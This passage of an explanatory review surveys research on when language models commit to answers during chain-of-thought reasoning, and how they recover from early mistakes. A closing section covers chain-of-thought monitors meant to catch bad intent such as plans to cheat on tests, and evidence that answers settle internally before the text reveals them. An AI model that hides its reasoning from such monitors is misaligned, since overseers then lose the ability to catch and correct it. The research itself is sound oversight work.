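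Lanham and colleagues also inserted a mistake into one sentence of the chain of thought and let the model continue from there. The tasks ranked in almost the same order as in the forced-answer test, which supports those results, because a mistake can change the answer only if the model uses the text.

The forced answer can match the final answer early simply because the question is easy. The model got 96 percent of the easiest science questions right without any reasoning, so it had little left to work out. Early matches are also common on harder questions. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a model on forecasting questions and found that the answer forced before any reasoning agreed with the model's usual answer 67 percent of the time.

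### The commitment boundary

The chains in the 2023 study averaged four sentences. Reasoning models now write hundreds or thousands of words, which leaves much more room for an answer to settle long before the end. The commitment boundary is the reasoning step after which the forced answer stays the same as the final one.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where a chain of thought settles on its answer. They studied three open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-4-26B, on competition mathematics (MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond).

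They cut each chain after every sentence and added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". The step confidence pᵢ is the highest probability that the model then gives to any token as the start of its answer after reading i sentences. With no reasoning, the confidence is p₀, and with the whole chain of n sentences it is pₙ. The gain from a sentence is

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

and Scalena and colleagues place the boundary at the sentence with the largest gain. They also set a threshold halfway between the starting and final confidence:

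τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀)

Below the threshold, the model counts as having no guess. Above it, the model has a "final guess" if the forced answer matches the answer it gives after the full chain, and a "mid-guess" if it doesn't. The following invented chain uses a threshold of 0.58.

| Sentences read | Forced answer | Step confidence | Gain | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0.20 | | No guess |
| 1 | 35 | 0.25 | 0.05 | No guess |
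| 2 | 35 | 0.65 | 0.40 | Mid-guess |
| 3 | 35 | 0.40 | −0.25 | No guess |
| 4 | 80 | 0.92 | 0.52 | Final guess |
| 5 | 80 | 0.90 | −0.02 | Final guess |
| 6 | 80 | 0.96 | 0.06 | Final guess |

The boundary here is sentence 4. If the gain at sentence 2 had been larger than 0.52, the rule would have put the boundary at a guess that the model later dropped, so the largest gain doesn't guarantee that the model has settled on its answer. In the real chains, though, Scalena and colleagues found that confidence stayed above the threshold after the boundary and that nearly all later guesses matched the final answer.

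The gain at the boundary was usually much larger than any other. In gpt-oss-20b's chains on MATH-500, the largest gain was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This may be due as much to mathematics as to the model, since a calculation often produces its result in a single line, and until then there is no answer to be confident about.

The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. It often fell 13 to 23 percent of the way through the chain in Gemma and 43 to 68 percent in gpt-oss-20b, with each range spanning the datasets. Because these positions are relative to the chain's full length, a model that writes more after finding its answer will have an earlier boundary even if it takes just as long to find it.

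The choice of chains also affects these figures. Scalena and colleagues dropped questions that the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. Including them would probably have moved the average boundary earlier. They also required the reasoning to raise the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. The remaining chains must therefore have led mostly to right answers, so they provide little evidence about models that settle early on wrong ones.

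A further filter removed chains in which two different answers began with the same token, such as 49 and 420, because confidence in "4" could reflect either answer. It removed about 9 percent of chains overall but 51 of Gemma's 90 chains on AIME 2025, so the figure for that combination is based on few chains.

### Guesses that the model gives up

Before the boundary, models often changed their answers. Of 4,366 chains that gpt-oss-20b wrote on MATH-500, 41 percent contained at least one mid-guess. The median length was 428 tokens for chains with no mid-guess, 609 for chains with one and 904 for chains with more. Different chains for the same question also tended to share their mid-guesses, with a median overlap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Particular problems seem to lead the model repeatedly to the same wrong guess, much as particular garden-path sentences mislead most readers.

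Some of these guesses may only be partial results. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) had three training stages of the open model Olmo-3-7B add four- or six-digit numbers, and forced answers before and during the reasoning. The model often gave the right sum before any reasoning, but its accuracy fell sharply after the first few steps and recovered only near the end. Dalton suggests that a model interrupted mid-column may report that column's result, even if it still has the information needed for the full answer. Probes could still read the carried digits from the hidden states partway through the chain, though somewhat less accurately than before it began.

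Dalton's results also show that the answer does not always settle early. In every combination of training stages, the answer was correct halfway through the chain and stayed correct at every later cut in at most 18.8 percent of cases. Written addition produces the digits one column at a time, so the complete answer comes late.

### Whether the later steps are idle

Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. To test this, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains of thought on AIME 2025 problems by adding or subtracting up to 5, then forced the model to answer. In one condition they altered numbers up to the boundary and removed everything after it. In the other they altered only numbers after the boundary and kept the whole chain.

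| Share of numbers altered | Answer preserved, alterations before the boundary | Answer preserved, alterations after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but the two tests also differed in what other text the model could see. When the researchers altered the earlier numbers, they also removed the later text, which might have repeated the correct numbers or the answer itself. When they altered the later numbers, the model still had the original reasoning that led to its answer. Altering the earlier numbers while keeping the later text would show how much of the gap comes from removing the later text.

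The figures for the later text are also hard to reconcile with the word "epiphenomenal". If those steps had no effect, altering them would not change the answer, yet it changed in 28 percent of runs when half of the numbers were altered. The later text can evidently change the answer when it disagrees with the earlier text, though in an unaltered chain the two usually agree.

Another problem is that Scalena and colleagues can label a guess as final only once they know how the chain ends. If a late check overturns an answer, the new answer becomes the final one and the old one becomes a mid-guess. Checks that change the answer therefore tend to fall before the boundary, and those after it mostly confirm the answer.

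Vitenko avoided this by stopping the model without knowing how the chain would end. On 387 questions, Qwen3-1.7B reasoned until it gave the same forced answer four times in a row. Returning that answer immediately lowered accuracy by 13.7 percentage points compared with letting the model continue. Ending the reasoning but letting the model write out its answer in its own way lowered accuracy by only 3.9 points. So, at least in a small model, an answer that looks settled can still improve, although much of the improvement doesn't require more private reasoning.

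Other figures from Vitenko help explain why the later steps so often seem to have no effect. In 1,000 chains, 42.6 percent of the paragraphs that began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait", came when the forced answer was already right. In 97 percent of those cases, the answer stayed the same after the check. That is the correct result when the answer is right, and the same habit may catch a wrong answer on another question.

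A forced answer can also differ from the one a chain would reach if it continued. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) took 90 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had the right answer. They inserted a sentence into its reasoning that claimed there was an error and gave a wrong answer as the correction. Answers forced right after this sentence were correct only 32.2 percent of the time. When the model was free to continue, it finished with the right answer 93.6 percent of the time, compared with 94.4 percent without the inserted sentence.

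This matters for the corruption test because Scalena and colleagues forced an answer directly after the altered text, before the model could point out in its reasoning that the numbers no longer made sense. A forced answer is what the model would output if interrupted, which is not always the answer it would most likely reach if it continued.

Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the later text is useless. They measure only its effect on the forced answer, and it might still influence the model's confidence or its replies to later questions. The truncation results show that the chain up to the boundary is usually enough to produce the final answer, so the rest is redundant in most of these chains, but they don't show that it has no causal effect.

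### Settling early on the right answer

A model that settles early on the right answer has nothing to revise, and continuing mostly wastes computation. But if it settles on a wrong answer, it is like the reader who still believes that the man hunted the deer. Forced answers stop changing in both cases, so researchers can only tell them apart by checking against the correct answer.

On standard mathematics problems, most early settling is harmless. Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) found in *Settle* that in 87.8 percent of Qwen3-4B's chains on MATH-500, the model reached the right answer early and gave it at every later point where the chain was cut. The median such chain settled 21 percent of the way through.

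They also collected 40,000 forced answers on problems of intermediate difficulty and used them to train the model to stop sooner. Of these, 20,089 were right and stayed right, while 689 were settled but wrong, so about 3 percent of the settled answers were wrong. The true share could be higher, since 46 percent of the chains reached the length limit, and some of those might have settled on a wrong answer later.

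A model can reach the right answer and then change it. In one chain from Brown and colleagues, the model worked out that the angle in a pie chart was 107 degrees, changed it to 106, and later returned to 107. But models seldom lose a right answer for good. Zhou, Rong and Lin took 379 points at which their 1.5-billion-parameter model had the right answer and generated four new continuations from each. At 348 of these points, all four continuations kept the right answer. Across all 379 points, continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

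These figures come from problems that the models usually solve, so it isn't surprising that the answers they settle on are usually right. The figures don't measure what happens on a question that invites a particular mistake.

### The car-wash question

In *Committed Before Reasoning* (July 2026), Jo studied a question of that kind. A user wants to wash a car, says the car wash is 100 meters away, and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. Jo collected 210 responses from Qwen3-8B, half of them with reasoning before the answer, using five sets of background instructions. The model recommended walking in 194 responses, driving in 10 and neither in 6.

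Reasoning made little difference. Nine of the ten correct responses used it, but the error rate with reasoning was still between 85 and 100 percent, depending on the instructions. Telling the model that the car was in the user's driveway didn't reliably help either. In one chain, the model discussed walking speed, the weather and effort, wrote "if the car is already parked near the car wash, maybe", and moved on without establishing where the car was.

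Jo nearly concluded that reasoning reduced errors, because some responses in the first run never reached an answer and this lowered the error rate. That run limited each response to 1,024 tokens, and the error rates with reasoning were between 45 and 95 percent. Of these responses, 35 contained no recommendation, and 31 of the 35 had run out of tokens in the middle of the reasoning. When Jo raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, every response finished and the apparent benefit disappeared.

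The evidence that the model had settled on walking *before* it reasoned is much weaker. Jo tested this with an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states, rather than with forced answering. The oracle's reading of the hidden states just before the recommendation was "walk" in 15 of 22 responses, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated text. The 15 included five of the six responses that went on to recommend driving, so walking may be the model's default, which longer reasoning occasionally overrides.

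However, the readings didn't become reliably stronger as the answer approached, and they depended heavily on how Jo phrased the question to the oracle. Given states from the recommendation itself, the oracle identified "walk" in 2 of 16 cases with one phrasing and in 11 of 16 with another. The responses show that Qwen3-8B consistently gets this question wrong and that reasoning seldom prevents the error, but they don't show when the error becomes fixed.

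The information also comes in a different order than in a garden-path sentence. The user mentions washing the car first and the short distance second, so the decisive fact comes before the misleading one. The model fails to use evidence it had from the start, and no later word forces it to reconsider.

### When the evidence stays in view

A model reasoning about a picture is in a similar position, since the picture remains available throughout. Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, examined multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text, had answered wrongly. They scored every option before the reasoning and after each quarter of it. In 33.8 percent of the errors, the wrong option had taken the lead by the midpoint and kept it at every later check.

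Before the reasoning began, the right option scored slightly higher on average, at 0.285 against 0.268. After a quarter of the text, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266. The researchers had selected chains that ended in an error, so the wrong option had to take the lead eventually, and only the timing is informative. Its lead after a quarter of the text was also very small, and about two-thirds of the errors settled after the midpoint.

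Pan and colleagues then replaced the picture with a blank, blurred or unrelated one while keeping the text the same. By the end of the reasoning, the original picture raised the right option's score by 0.074 and the wrong one's by only 0.015. The picture therefore still pushed the model toward the right option, but the written reasoning outweighed it. When they left the reasoning unchanged and shifted some of the model's attention from the text to relevant parts of the picture, accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points across six models and five benchmarks. This supports the idea that the text was suppressing usable evidence, though this gain accounts for only a small share of the errors.

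How early a model settles on a wrong answer also depends on what misleads it. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) compared false medical evidence with cues that only suggested a wrong answer. In chains where the reasoning model R1-14B followed the cue without mentioning it, the wrong answer reached a probability of one half about 35 percent of the way through when the cue was false evidence, and 72 percent of the way through when it was a suggested answer. There were no matching chains without a cue, so the 72 percent figure may partly reflect when the model would have settled on an answer anyway.

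### Starting a puzzle on the wrong branch

None of these studies shows how much damage an early mistake does by itself, because a hard problem could cause both the mistake and the wrong answer. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with grid puzzles, such as connecting numbered islands with bridges. It defined premature commitment as adopting a provably wrong configuration and keeping it for at least three steps. A second model found premature commitment in 32 percent of 455 failed chains of thought from DeepSeek V3.2.

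To test whether it causes failure, they gave DeepSeek the beginning of a solution and asked it to continue. The normal version contained about 15 percent of a correct solution. The other version started with a wrong move, continued from it, and stopped before any obvious rule violation. The wrong start lowered accuracy by 20.8 percentage points on the bridge puzzles and by 11.3 on a puzzle about lines of sight through mirrors.

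The normal version gave the model a head start, which could have exaggerated the harm, but Maniparambil and colleagues found that the model was about as accurate with the head start as it usually is. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the wrong moves. However, the researchers supplied those moves and tested only one model, so a model's own early mistakes could do more or less harm.

Repeating the same reasoning was about as common in failed chains as premature commitment, but adding such repetition to the start of a solution didn't lower accuracy. *AbductionBench* (2026) tested eight models on finding the best explanation for a set of observations. Chains that ended wrongly had more unresolved contradictions than correct chains did, starting from the first steps, before the model had settled on any explanation. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some wrong chains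 show signs of trouble before the model has made a commitment it could revise.

Maniparambil and colleagues also tried to prevent premature commitment in the bridge puzzles by changing the prompt. They tested 11 conditions, including worked examples, instructions to plan ahead and demonstrations of recovering from a mistake. None significantly improved accuracy on the hard puzzles, and most made it worse.

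## Whether models correct an early mistake

Changing the prompt did little to keep DeepSeek from following a wrong line of reasoning on a bridge puzzle, so it matters whether a model can correct its own mistake. Its chances depend on the information it has. It may reread its answer with no new information, a user may tell it that the answer is wrong, or a later message may contradict an assumption it made to fill a gap in a request. The last case is the closest to a garden path.

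### Rereading with nothing new to go on

Early attempts at unaided self-correction mostly failed. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to fix their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their accuracy sometimes fell when they tried. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Part of the problem was finding the mistake. Tyen and colleagues reported in 2024 that models could fix an error if told where it was, but had difficulty identifying the first wrong step in a chain of thought.

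*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) used Tyen and colleagues' test on newer models to see whether training models to reason had changed this. The table shows how often four of the models located the first error.

| Task | GPT-4 | o3 | Qwen3-30B, instruct version | Qwen3-30B, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing nested brackets | 17% | 89% | 15% | 38% |
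| Logical deduction | 41% | 83% | 57% | 77% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44% | 91% | 76% | 76% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62% | 92% | 83% | 84% |
| Sorting words | 35% | 64% | 3% | 51% |

The two Qwen models are the same size, so comparing them gives the best idea of what the reasoning training adds. The training helped a good deal on three tasks and made no difference on the other two, where the instruct version was already fairly accurate.

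### Errors planted in a model's own reasoning

Finding an error in a finished text is a different skill from noticing one while writing. Von Recum and colleagues therefore had nine open reasoning models solve problems in mathematics, science and logic, then cut each chain of thought at five points between 10 and 90 percent of its length. At each cut, they changed the text and let the same model continue. The changes were harmless (such as a paraphrase), irrelevant (such as a paragraph from Wikipedia) or misleading (such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical "fact"). They sampled eight continuations each time and counted a problem as recovered if at least five reached the right answer.

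Recovery was nearly perfect in most conditions. It was worse after early changes than late ones, and worst in the smallest model. In a further test, one model continued another's chain after a change at the 30 percent mark. The 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered on 65 percent of problems when it continued its own chains and 67 percent when it continued those of QwQ-32B, a much stronger model. QwQ-32B recovered on 99 percent with its own chains and 97 percent with the small model's. So recovery depended almost entirely on which model continued the chain.

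These rates probably overstate how well models recover from their own mistakes. The researchers kept only problems that all nine models had solved, and the models resumed right after the planted text, before any later steps depended on it. Another language model wrote the steps that were meant to be wrong, but not all of them were. In the published example, the problem says that placing a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number 12 less than nine times the original. The supposedly faulty step sets the new number equal to 500 plus the original, which is correct, and then repeats the condition from the problem.

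Models do worse when the misleading text comes first. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) put an unhelpful thought at the start of the reasoning, and according to von Recum and colleagues, the models struggled to recover. A wrong opening also lowered accuracy on the bridge puzzles.

They also do worse with errors that arise naturally. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) covers models with and without reasoning training, and defines recovery as reaching the right answer in a chain with at least one detected failure. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about pictures, the recovery rate was around 46 percent, and the two kinds of model recovered about equally often. The reasoning models did better overall because they made fewer errors. The recovery rate was 39 points higher in chains where a model corrected itself than in other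 chains with a failure, but this is only a correlation, and models may simply notice the easier errors.

A model can reach the right answer without correcting its mistake in the text. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, found that even models not trained in long reasoning often overcame planted errors, sometimes by pointing them out and sometimes without comment. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes chains of reasoning that remain corrupted to the end and still lead to a correct answer. In such cases the model may have worked around the error or ignored the chain.

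When models did react openly, they tended to write something like "Wait". Von Recum and colleagues found that about 15 percent of the sentences in an untouched chain expressed doubt. That share rose sharply after noise or misleading text, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing removed most of the hedging, and the models continued in the more confident style. Accuracy then fell more consistently than after any other change, although the content was the same. This suggests that expressing doubt helps, but the paraphrase also made many chains much shorter, which could have lowered accuracy by itself. Adding "Wait" by hand after a wrong step raised recovery by less than one percentage point on the logic problems, where there was little room for improvement.

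### Why wrong answers stand

Models that answer directly rarely retract an answer. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yuqing Yang and Robin Jia studied three such models, of 7 or 8 billion parameters. For example, they asked for a politician born in New York City, started the reply with "Hillary Clinton", a wrong answer the model had given before, and let the model continue. They used only wrong answers that conflicted with the model's own replies to separate questions, such as where Clinton was born, so the model had the knowledge it needed.

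Llama-3.1-8B retracted 26 percent of these wrong answers, Olmo-2-7B 13 percent and Qwen2.5-7B 11 percent. On questions that asked for a celebrity by naming a lesser-known parent, such as "Name a child of Joe Jackson", the rates were 15, 1.5 and 3 percent respectively. Retractions were usually justified.

Yang and Jia suspected that a model represents an answer as true when giving it, regardless of how it would judge that answer if asked separately. They trained a probe on right and wrong answers to unrelated trivia questions and applied it to the hidden states just after each new answer. The probe was poor at detecting whether an answer was correct but much better at predicting whether the model would retract it. They took the probe's output as a measure of the model's momentary belief.

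To find out whether this belief causes retraction, they changed it directly:

v = average hidden state after right answers − average hidden state after wrong answers

new state = old state ± α × v

The researchers applied this change, with strength α, only at the last token of the answer. Subtracting v, which pushes the state toward "this is wrong", made the models retract more than 70 percent of all their answers, while adding v made them retract almost none. The direction came from trivia questions, so its effect on other questions is good evidence that it reflects something like a general belief. But subtracting v does not make a model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In one version of the test, Llama retracted 97 percent of its wrong answers after the change, yet only half of the answers it retracted were wrong. When the researchers used a separate probe to select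 which answers to apply the change to, Llama retracted 74 percent of its wrong answers, and 81 percent of the answers it retracted were wrong.

Some errors go uncorrected because the model stops writing. On questions like the one about New York, Llama ended its reply right after the answer about three quarters of the time. When the researchers added the word "is", so that Llama had to say more about Clinton, the share of wrong answers it retracted rose from 26 to 57 percent. Adding the word had no effect on the celebrity questions.

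They also used activation patching to see how the changed belief reaches later text. In attention, weights determine how much a later token draws on an earlier one, and value vectors hold the information it receives. Copying the value vectors at the end of the answer from the altered run raised retraction of wrong answers from 57 to 98 percent, as much as the full change did. Copying the weights raised it only to 59 percent. The information stored at the answer therefore matters more than how strongly the model later attends to it. Ding's patching result is consistent with this, since the abandoned reading influenced later text through the states stored at "the deer".

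### When the user rejects an answer

Feedback may show that a model has made a mistake without showing what the mistake was. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that asks a user about departure times. The user answers "Not before 6 p.m.", but the assistant records that the flight must leave before 6 and proposes a flight that the user rejects. The rejection doesn't show which recorded constraint was wrong. A disambiguating word such as "ran" is more helpful because it points the reader to the noun phrase beside it.

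Their system, Loci, looks for the constraint that best explains the rejection. For each constraint i, it computes the probability that the constraint has excluded what the user really wants:

cᵢ = Σ b(x) × [1 − ℓᵢ(x)]

The sum runs over everything the user might want. b(x) is the probability of option x given the recorded constraints and the rejection, and ℓᵢ(x) is 1 if constraint i allows x and 0 if it doesn't. In the simplest case, exactly one constraint is faulty, all options are equally likely, and all constraints are equally reliable. If six of the remaining flights break only the time constraint and two break only a price limit, the time constraint is faulty with probability 6/8.

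Loci deletes a constraint if its score is high, asks the user about it if the score is middling, and otherwise continues. Across four domains, it needed 46 to 79 percent fewer extra turns to recover than the best alternative. This resembles the selective reanalysis that Frazier and Rayner proposed for human readers, but here a separate program does the reanalysis, using an explicit list of interpretations that a language model doesn't ordinarily keep. The tests also assume that users answer the checking questions reliably.

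### A task revealed piece by piece

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when users reveal a task over several messages. One of its problems asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. When the problem is split up, the user first asks only "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and supplies the other facts in later messages. A model that knows the rate and the target but not the melting would naturally answer 3 hours. Jay loses 8 snowballs an hour to melting, so the right answer is 5 hours, and the model has to revise its first answer.

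"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including code, database queries and arithmetic, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Another model played the user and gave the instruction in pieces over several turns. The models scored an average of 39 percent lower than when they got the whole instruction at once. When the researchers instead listed all the pieces in a single message, the models kept 95.1 percent of their original score, so the wording of the pieces explains little of the loss. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the rest.

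The models mostly became less consistent, so a model that failed at a task in one conversation could often succeed at it in another. Scores in a model's better runs, measured at the 90th percentile, fell by 16 percent, but the gap between its better and worse runs on the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. A gap of about 30 points remained even when both the model and the simulated user ran at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness.

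Laban and colleagues attribute much of the problem to early assumptions. On the code and arithmetic tasks, they sorted conversations by when the model first attempted a full answer.

| First attempt, as a share of the conversation | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0–20% | 30.9 |
| 20–40% | 40.5 |
| 40–60% | 51.7 |
| 60–80% | 60.4 |
| 80–100% | 64.4 |

One possible explanation is that an early attempt contains guesses about missing details, which the model fails to discard when the details arrive. Answers also grew longer with each attempt, and the last ones were 20 to 300 percent longer than answers to the whole instruction. This is consistent with the model adding to a draft instead of starting over.

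The table shows only a correlation, which may arise because some tasks both tempt a model to answer early and are hard to get right. Some of the loss also has little to do with commitment, because the models neglected the middle of the conversation. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20 percent of the citations were to documents from that turn, and only about 8 percent each were to documents from the second and third turns.

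### Newer models and rival explanations

The problem has shrunk but not disappeared. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test in early 2026 on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33 percent, though some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on five models and found losses, on a 100-point scale, of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Because these losses are in points, they aren't directly comparable to the percentages.

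If the model's own early answers cause the loss, removing them should recover most of the lost score. Li and colleagues replayed each conversation with the same user messages but replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged." The average score rose by only 2.7 points, about a seventh of the average loss. On tasks scored right or wrong, 50.9 percent of the failed conversations now succeeded, but 14.7 percent of the successful ones now failed. Some of these changes would probably have occurred on any rerun, because the models' behavior varied between runs. The effect ranged from a gain of 22.3 points on calling software tools to a loss of 13.3 on code, where an earlier draft is presumably often useful.

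This makes early answers look like a smaller cause than Laban and colleagues suggested, though the test may underestimate their harm. Blanking the replies removes correct work along with mistakes. It also removes the model's questions, without which a user's bare "yes" means little.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation: the models are capable enough but misunderstand what the user wants. This need not conflict with early commitment, since a model can misjudge the user because it settled too soon on what the request meant.

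Models can also learn to wait before committing to an answer. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 44.7 to 71.7 percent on tasks presented piece by piece over several turns. Part of the training taught the model to defer its answer during the intermediate turns, so the gain may come more from making fewer early commitments than from revising them better.

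### Giving up a right answer

More checking is only useful if it corrects more answers than it spoils. As the truncation studies showed, a model seldom loses a right answer for good by reasoning further. Zhou, Rong and Lin's November 2026 study, *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, also explains how to measure the risk. At any point in a chain of thought, it distinguishes the probability that the answer is right if the model stops now, which it calls the commitment, from the probability that the final answer will be right if the model continues, which it calls the verdict. The expected gain from stopping is the difference:

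gain from stopping = P(right if forced to answer now) − P(right at the end)

Suppose two chains of reasoning each have a 50 percent chance of ending with the right answer, but if interrupted, the first would be right 75 percent of the time and the second only 25 percent. Stopping early would then raise accuracy by 25 percentage points for the first chain and lower it by 25 for the second. A forecast of the final answer, however accurate, can't distinguish the two chains, and neither can a forced answer by itself.

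The distinction matters because people often judge long reasoning by the accuracy of the chains still running at each length, and that accuracy tends to fall. Zhou, Rong and Lin show that it can fall without any answer getting worse. If three of four chains hold the right answer and two of those three finish, accuracy among the remaining chains drops from 75 to 50 percent, even though no answer has changed. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Accuracy within the chains that kept going rose by 8.5 points over that range, but the average lost 16.8 points because the chains that finished were mostly correct. The researchers found the same pattern in six models of up to 8 billion parameters.

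The losses are concentrated in a few problems. The small model held a right answer at 379 points, and at 12 of them the original chain had gone on to a wrong one. New continuations from those 12 points kept the right answer only 47.9 percent of the time, compared with 98.0 percent from the others. A perfect rule that stopped every chain at its best moment would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points in this model and 2.5 in a 7-billion-parameter one. None of the practical stopping rules tested improved accuracy while saving tokens. These results all come from mathematics, where a model can recheck its work, and they may not hold for questions of fact or judgment.

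### Continuing, restating or starting again

A user who notices that a conversation has gone wrong can carry on, restate the request in the same conversation or start a new conversation. Laban and colleagues compared all three on four of their tasks. To restate the request, they added a final message that repeated every piece of the instruction. The new conversation contained the same pieces in one message. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) adds results for a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, using a method that restarts from a clean context.

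| Model and tasks | Carrying on | Restating in the same conversation | Starting afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, four tasks | 50.4 | 66.5 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o, four tasks | 59.1 | 76.6 | 90.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, database queries | 56.1 | – | 75.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, code | 83.0 | – | 92.0 |

Restating the information helped considerably, but both older models scored another 14 to 18 points higher when they received the same information without the earlier conversation. This is the clearest evidence that the earlier text itself harms performance. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4-mini scored 69.2 percent when only its own replies were deleted, which is between its scores for continuing the conversation and for starting over.

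Starting over works well here because the user's messages contain everything the task requires. It would lose useful work if the model had already found a bug or agreed on a plan with the user. In those cases, removing only the mistaken part should work better, if someone can identify it. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take that summary to a new conversation. The summary can also contain the mistake, so the user should check it first.

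### Prediction or resemblance

Research on garden-path sentences gives a reason to expect that starting a new conversation will work better than restating information in the existing one. A correction has to compete with the model's internal states for the earlier text, which later text doesn't change. But the states for useful text persist in the same way, so we can predict from the architecture that old replies will have an influence, but not that it will be harmful. Removing old replies made the models worse at code.

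More specific predictions have weaker support. People find a misreading harder to repair the longer they have held it, which suggests that a model's earliest replies do the most damage. Li and colleagues tested failed conversations by blanking one reply at a time. Of the failed conversations on right-or-wrong tasks, 48 percent had at least one reply whose removal turned failure into success. Yet early replies were only slightly more harmful than late ones (a correlation of −0.139 between a reply's position and the benefit of removing it). In Qwen3-14B, removing a harmful reply changed the later hidden states more than removing a neutral one did, but no single internal sign distinguished the harmful replies across tasks.

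Model size is another mismatch. The residue of an abandoned reading doesn't shrink steadily as models grow, whereas recovery from planted errors improves greatly.

Two models tested in both lines of research show the opposite of what a connection would predict. After Ding's correction about the meeting, "Thursday" still influenced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but not Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If that influence kept mistakes in place, Llama should retract less often than Qwen, but in Yang and Jia's tests it retracted wrong answers more than twice as often. Two models are far too few to rule out a connection, and a correction from the user differs from a spontaneous retraction. Until someone measures lingering influence and recovery in the same set of models, the garden-path findings are better used to suggest hypotheses about these failures than to predict them.

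## What early commitment means for oversight

When a model doesn't correct its own mistake, someone else has to catch it, and the obvious place to look is the model's chain of thought. Developers also hope to find bad intent there, such as a plan to cheat on a test. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues for using a monitor, a second model that reads the reasoning and flags suspicious steps. The developer can then block the response or examine it more closely.

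Their main argument is based on how a transformer works. Information moves only upwards through the layers, so a result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it as a token and then processes that token. A long series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, and models trained on human writing tend to use words with their usual meanings. Models also often reason in writing when they don't need to, but further training could remove this habit.

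If a model settles on its answer before writing anything, it didn't need the text to get there, and a monitor has to rely on the model's tendency to explain itself. The timing also matters for a monitor meant to step in partway, because it can react to a commitment only once that commitment appears in the text.

### Answers that are readable before the text shows them

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured how far the text lags behind the answer in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions with four options, taken from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and from the much harder GPQA-Diamond. At the same points in each chain of thought, they predicted the model's final choice in three ways:

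- An attention probe read the hidden states of all the text so far, with learned weights for how much each token counts. Ordinary probes, which read one token at a time, did little better than chance.
- Forced answering made the model choose immediately.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option that the model had settled on, or replied "N/A" if the text didn't show one yet.

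On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, and the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. To measure this difference, Boppana and colleagues calculated how fast each method's accuracy rose in each 5 percent of the chain, then averaged the difference in these rates between two methods. A value near zero means the answer became readable in the text about as fast as it did in the model's internals.

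| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

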